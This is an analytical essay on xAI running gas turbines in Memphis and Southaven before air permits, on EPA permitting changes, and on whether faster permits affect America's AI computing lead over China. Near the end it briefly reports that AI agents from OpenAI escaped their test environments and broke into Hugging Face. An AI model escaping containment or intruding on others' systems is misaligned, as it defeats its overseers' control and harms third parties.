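The state published the draft permit on 16 January, closed comments on 17 February and approved the plant on 10 March. Dropping the comment period would have saved about one month of the seven-month process.

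By not waiting for the permanent plant, xAI gained more than a year, since some of the plant's turbines were still delayed in July 2026. A faster permit would not have saved all of that time, because suppliers caused part of the delay.

The law gives a company in a hurry little reason to wait for a permit. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year for one continuous violation. By the earlier estimate, an idle one-gigawatt site could cost $700 million a year in interest. The fine would exceed that only if a court counted many violations. For example, if it counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year.

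### Whether new federal rules would allow this elsewhere

In January 2026 the EPA said that turbines like xAI's need permits before they run, even if they are portable. Thermal images that Floodlight took nearly two weeks later showed 15 unpermitted turbines operating in Southaven. In Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, said he would have expected at least a stop-work order. xAI later added 42 turbines.

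The EPA's new turbine standards also set looser limits on nitrogen oxides for turbines that stay at one site for 24 months or less. Those limits are minimum requirements, and a large plant still needs a permit based on the best available controls. But a developer could cite them to argue that water injection is enough for a temporary plant.

The EPA's proposal to let companies build the non-polluting parts of a plant before they have an air permit would cover some of what xAI did. The NAACP lists concrete pads, transformers and electrical lines among the work in Southaven. Under the proposal, a company could probably do much of that work before it had a permit, but it still could not run the turbines. A developer elsewhere could save construction time, but regulators would be deciding on a plant that was already partly built.

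BAAJA does not change air permits for gas plants, so as of December 2026 no federal change makes xAI's sequence lawful in another state. Brown's ruling does not bind judges elsewhere, but she based it on federal rules that Mississippi had adopted, and many other states use the same rules.

Enforcement is less certain. Mississippi approved the turbines and the Justice Department sided with the company, leaving the NAACP to enforce the federal rule through a lawsuit. If a higher court accepts that the government can end such suits, the permit requirement will still exist, but neighbours will have no way to enforce it when officials choose not to.

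## Does the race with China turn on faster permits?

xAI gained about half a year in Memphis by starting its turbines before it had a permit. Six months sounds like a lot in a race. But the race argument needs more than a delay. The American lead over China must also depend on having data centres at home, and a larger lead must be worth what the public gives up.

### The lead in computing power

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates the site's computing power from satellite images. The size and number of the cooling units showed roughly how much electricity the servers could use, and Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales suggested which chips were inside. The estimate is equivalent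 to 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a common unit. Colossus 2, xAI's campus in Memphis, has about 14 times as much computing power.

Horinger's estimated computing capacity could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

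Three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres are in China, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). That count could exaggerate America's lead if China spreads its chips over many smaller sites, and it uses Epoch's tracker, which covered only about 44% of the world's AI computing power in September. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

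Estimates of the national gap in computing power are smaller than the gap between the two sites. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts American computing power at roughly seven times China's in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives a ratio of nine to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) uses a ratio of six or seven to one, comparing the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, in China or abroad.

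The lead in AI models is much narrower, at six to nine months by Wang's estimate. Chinese developers can catch up partly by training on the answers that American models give, a method called distillation. Parrack warns that if they also stole a finished model or copied the methods behind it, they could erase much of the lead overnight. Faster permits would not prevent that.

### Why China's electricity has not closed the gap

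The White House is right that China builds power plants much faster than the United States. China added roughly 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States about 50, according to the two governments' figures. China also uses about twice as much electricity overall, but American data centres used more than Chinese ones in 2024, an estimated 184 to 231 terawatt-hours against 140, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*.

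China has plenty of electricity but too few chips. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output, and its newest chip is about a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's computing power this year.

At Horinger, about 113,000 chips run on 170 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 2.3 gigawatts, which is about 0.5% of the generating capacity China added in 2024. Most of that new capacity was wind and solar, which on average produce well below their maximum, but China could still power many times more chips than it can get.

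American export controls are a large part of the reason. They keep China from buying the machines that print the densest chips, so Huawei's manufacturer cannot fit as many transistors on each chip. High-bandwidth memory is even scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of it as China will be able to make in 2028, Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

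Cheap power does help China a little, because a country with power to spare can run less efficient chips. Colossus 2 gets about 1,200 H100-equivalents from each megawatt and Horinger about 480, so a Chinese developer using Huawei chips needs around two and a half times as much electricity for the same work.

### If electricity becomes the limit

Supporters of faster permits can reply that China's chip shortage will end, and that American developers would then be competing with a country that has enough chips and far more power. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 forum post, thought this gave China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030. Researchers at CNAS (2025) warned that other undemocratic countries with readily available energy and flexible rules could also surpass the United States. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors call the American lead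 fragile because of the grid, permitting rules and political opposition, but they note that American projects move faster than those in most other countries.

This is the best case for acting now, but it depends on timing. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. They think China probably won't have its own machines for printing the densest chips until after then. The full Epoch AI report expects Huawei's main constraint to start shifting by 2028 from memory to the performance of each chip, which is still a problem with chips. These forecasts could be wrong, and a breakthrough in chipmaking would bring the date forward.

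If electricity becomes the limit on AI in the early 2030s, the United States needs to start long projects such as power lines now. That is a reason to approve power lines and grid connections faster. It is a much weaker reason to speed up approval of a gas plant that one company wants to run in 2027, when China will still be short of chips. The later date also gives Congress time to pay for more staff and broad regional studies, which save time without removing a check.

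### Algorithms and computing power

Better algorithms can substitute for more computing power. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the computing power could reach the same level about 13 months later, as long as its algorithms kept up.

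Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, though the largest may have used more.

Horinger could do a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 81,000 of them could perform 8.1 × 10¹⁹. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, but if they manage a third of that speed, the run would take 43 days. A Chinese developer with the right algorithms would not need a site the size of Colossus 2 to train a model like most of Anthropic's.

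Finding those algorithms also takes computing power, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and most ideas fail. One simple formula for this appears in a forum post by Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

Software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

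Halving the computing power while keeping the same researchers would slow progress by 27%, because 0.5 to the power of 0.45 is 0.73. The exponents are a modelling choice, but Parrack's estimate is similar. He thinks a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast.

Some algorithms also work better in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% in a small run but makes a huge one four times as efficient. A lab with few chips would gain less from copying such a technique.

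Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put more weight on computing power. In their model, investment in computing power also drives algorithmic progress, so the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to computing power. They assume that AI can't keep improving its own software without more chips. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

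*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing about fourfold a year. A lead in AI therefore depends on computing power, but mostly on the total across many sites.

### What a six-month delay costs

Suppose a site as powerful as Colossus 2, with about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, was due to open in July 2026 but opened six months late.

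Liang reports that the largest sites then had the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27% of the world's AI computing power, so the world total was about 44 million. If three-quarters of that was in the United States, the country had about 33 million, and the late site would have added 3.5%.

The total is also growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, it would grow 1.8-fold in six months, so the country would have about 60 million by January 2027, and the missing site would be only 1.9% of that. The country would add 3.5% in about 11 days, so the delay would leave it 11 days behind schedule at first and six days behind by the end, when the site's opening would close the gap.

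The result is very different if many sites are late. The table assumes that the United States starts with seven times China's computing power and that China builds on schedule.

| What opens six months late | American computing power below plan | Lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| One site the size of Colossus 2 | 3.5%, falling to 1.9% | 6.8 to 1 |
| A tenth of all new capacity | 4.5% | 6.7 to 1 |
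| All new capacity | 45% | 3.9 to 1 |

The race argument cannot be dismissed, because the lead would shrink by almost half if slow permits delayed every American site by six months (last row). But few AI data centres seem to need a full federal review, and for many others the grid connection or equipment determines the opening date. The second row is probably closer to the effect federal permitting can have, and even its figure of a tenth may be too high.

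These sums assume the late site's chips sit idle, but if chips are scarce, another site would probably use them. In *Datacenters 2027*, SemiAnalysis researchers Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count 40 campuses at an advanced stage of construction for 2027, with more than 24 gigawatts between them, and warn that the shortage could move to chips. On the other hand, growth may be slowing: the computing power sold each quarter is rising only about 2.5-fold a year, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You. At that rate, the country would start about two weeks behind.

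For research, the national loss is smaller still. If Tadepalli's formula applied to the whole country, the late site would delay progress by about two days over the six months. But the company that owns the site could lose much more. A lab that expected 30% of its computing power from one site would work about 15% more slowly without it and fall almost a month behind its rivals, which helps explain why xAI was in such a hurry. Since 2024, several companies in turn have had the world's largest AI data centre, and the record size doubles about every seven months, so a firm that waits can lose its place while the United States keeps its lead.

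### Whether the policy fits its reason

If computing power decides the race, chip policy seems to affect the gap between the US and China much more than permits do. Rhodium Group compares a relaxed scenario, in which Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies, with one of strict enforcement against rentals, smuggling and sales of the H200, a more advanced Nvidia chip than the H100.

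| American policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Grows slowly | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Relaxed | Grows quickly | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | Grows slowly | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Strict | Grows quickly | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

These are scenarios, and Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere between the two. But chip policy changes the 2027 gap from 7 to 12, while the six-month delay at one site changes it from 7 to 6.8.

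The administration has licensed H200 sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million of them, if all arrived in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so three million would raise China's total from roughly 4.7 million H100-equivalents to 7.7 million. The American lead would fall from 7 times China's total to about 4.3 times, nearly as large a drop as delaying every new American site by six months would cause. Actual sales may be much smaller.

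Smuggling has also given China a lot of computing power. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, nearly nine times the power that Horinger uses. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China, because many servers go through other countries. They concede that some of these servers are ordinary ones. They sell data on the chip industry, but the trade figures are public.

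On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in data centres abroad, and required licences for sales to five countries where smuggling is a high risk. These rules fit the race argument much better than the H200 licences do. But Nanos and colleagues say Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick 2026) argues that American cloud services also give Chinese models a way to spread. A faster permit for a data centre helps the United States in the race only if the data centre's customers are on the American side.

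Supporters of chip sales to China, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that tighter controls would push the country to make its own chips sooner, and that it is better to keep it dependent on American ones. They could be right. But anyone who would tolerate China having a few million American chips will find it hard to argue that a few months' delay at one American site is unacceptable.

Building abroad raises a similar difficulty. The administration promotes exports of American AI hardware, and Gulf states are offering energy and money to attract developers. If data centres there count towards the American lead, a developer facing a slow permit in Virginia can build in the Gulf instead, which weakens the case for building at home. If they don't count, perhaps because a foreign government could seize them or let rivals in, then exporting the hardware undermines the reason for fast-tracking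 permits. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors want democracies to build together, which would keep the sites in friendlier countries.

The administration's treatment of wind and solar is harder to defend as a way to compete with China. It cites China's growth as the reason to hurry, but it has slowed the two sources that supplied most of the generating capacity China added in 2024.

### Is there a finish line?

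By comparing the AI race to the space race, the White House assumes that one side will win and the contest will end. Rhodium Group thinks the main question is whether full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human help, would give the frontrunner a decisive lead. If its effects came gradually, a country a few months behind could still catch up.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, doubts that China is running the same race. He told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks (Chan (2026), *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). A country with that goal would care more about using AI in factories and offices than about training the best model first. But Chan also describes a Chinese effort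 that covers everything from chips to applications, and the government could change its goals if AI turns out to be more powerful than it expected.

The value of faster permits depends heavily on when a breakthrough comes. If the race will be over in a year, a permit issued now comes too late, because construction usually takes longer than that. Enforcing the chip controls is one of the few measures that could work that quickly. If the race lasts for decades, a delay of some months matters little. Faster permits would help most if the decisive years fall between about 2028 and the early 2030s. Nobody knows whether they will, but a cautious government might reasonably prepare for that case.

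### Whether racing makes AI more dangerous

A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to skip safety checks as well as environmental ones. Parrack argues that American companies have already lost time by rushing. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. Parrack writes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Many of the permit delays that supporters of fast-tracking want to remove are about that long.

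He proposes "pacing", which means running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by limiting the computing power labs spend on it, while people keep using existing AI. He thinks the United States can do this and stay ahead because its main advantage is its computing power, not its lead of a few months in research. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one. If China spends half a unit on research and the United States matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for other uses and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one.

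This calculation simplifies the real world. American computing power is split among several competing companies, and Parrack considers the possibility that Beijing could pool China's while Washington could not pool its own. He also considers what happens if export controls fail, a serious worry given how many chips have already reached China. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, adds that the United States must get China to show restraint too.

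Pacing AI research may be compatible with fast permits. If a large lead in computing power makes it safe to slow down, someone who fears a race in AI research might still want data centres built quickly, provided labs don't use them all to speed up that research. Kaplan supports limits on frontier development that labs would tie to their ability to understand and monitor their models, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed something similar. For now, adopting such limits would be voluntary. Without a binding limit, a developer that gets its site sooner can use the extra chips to speed up its AI research.
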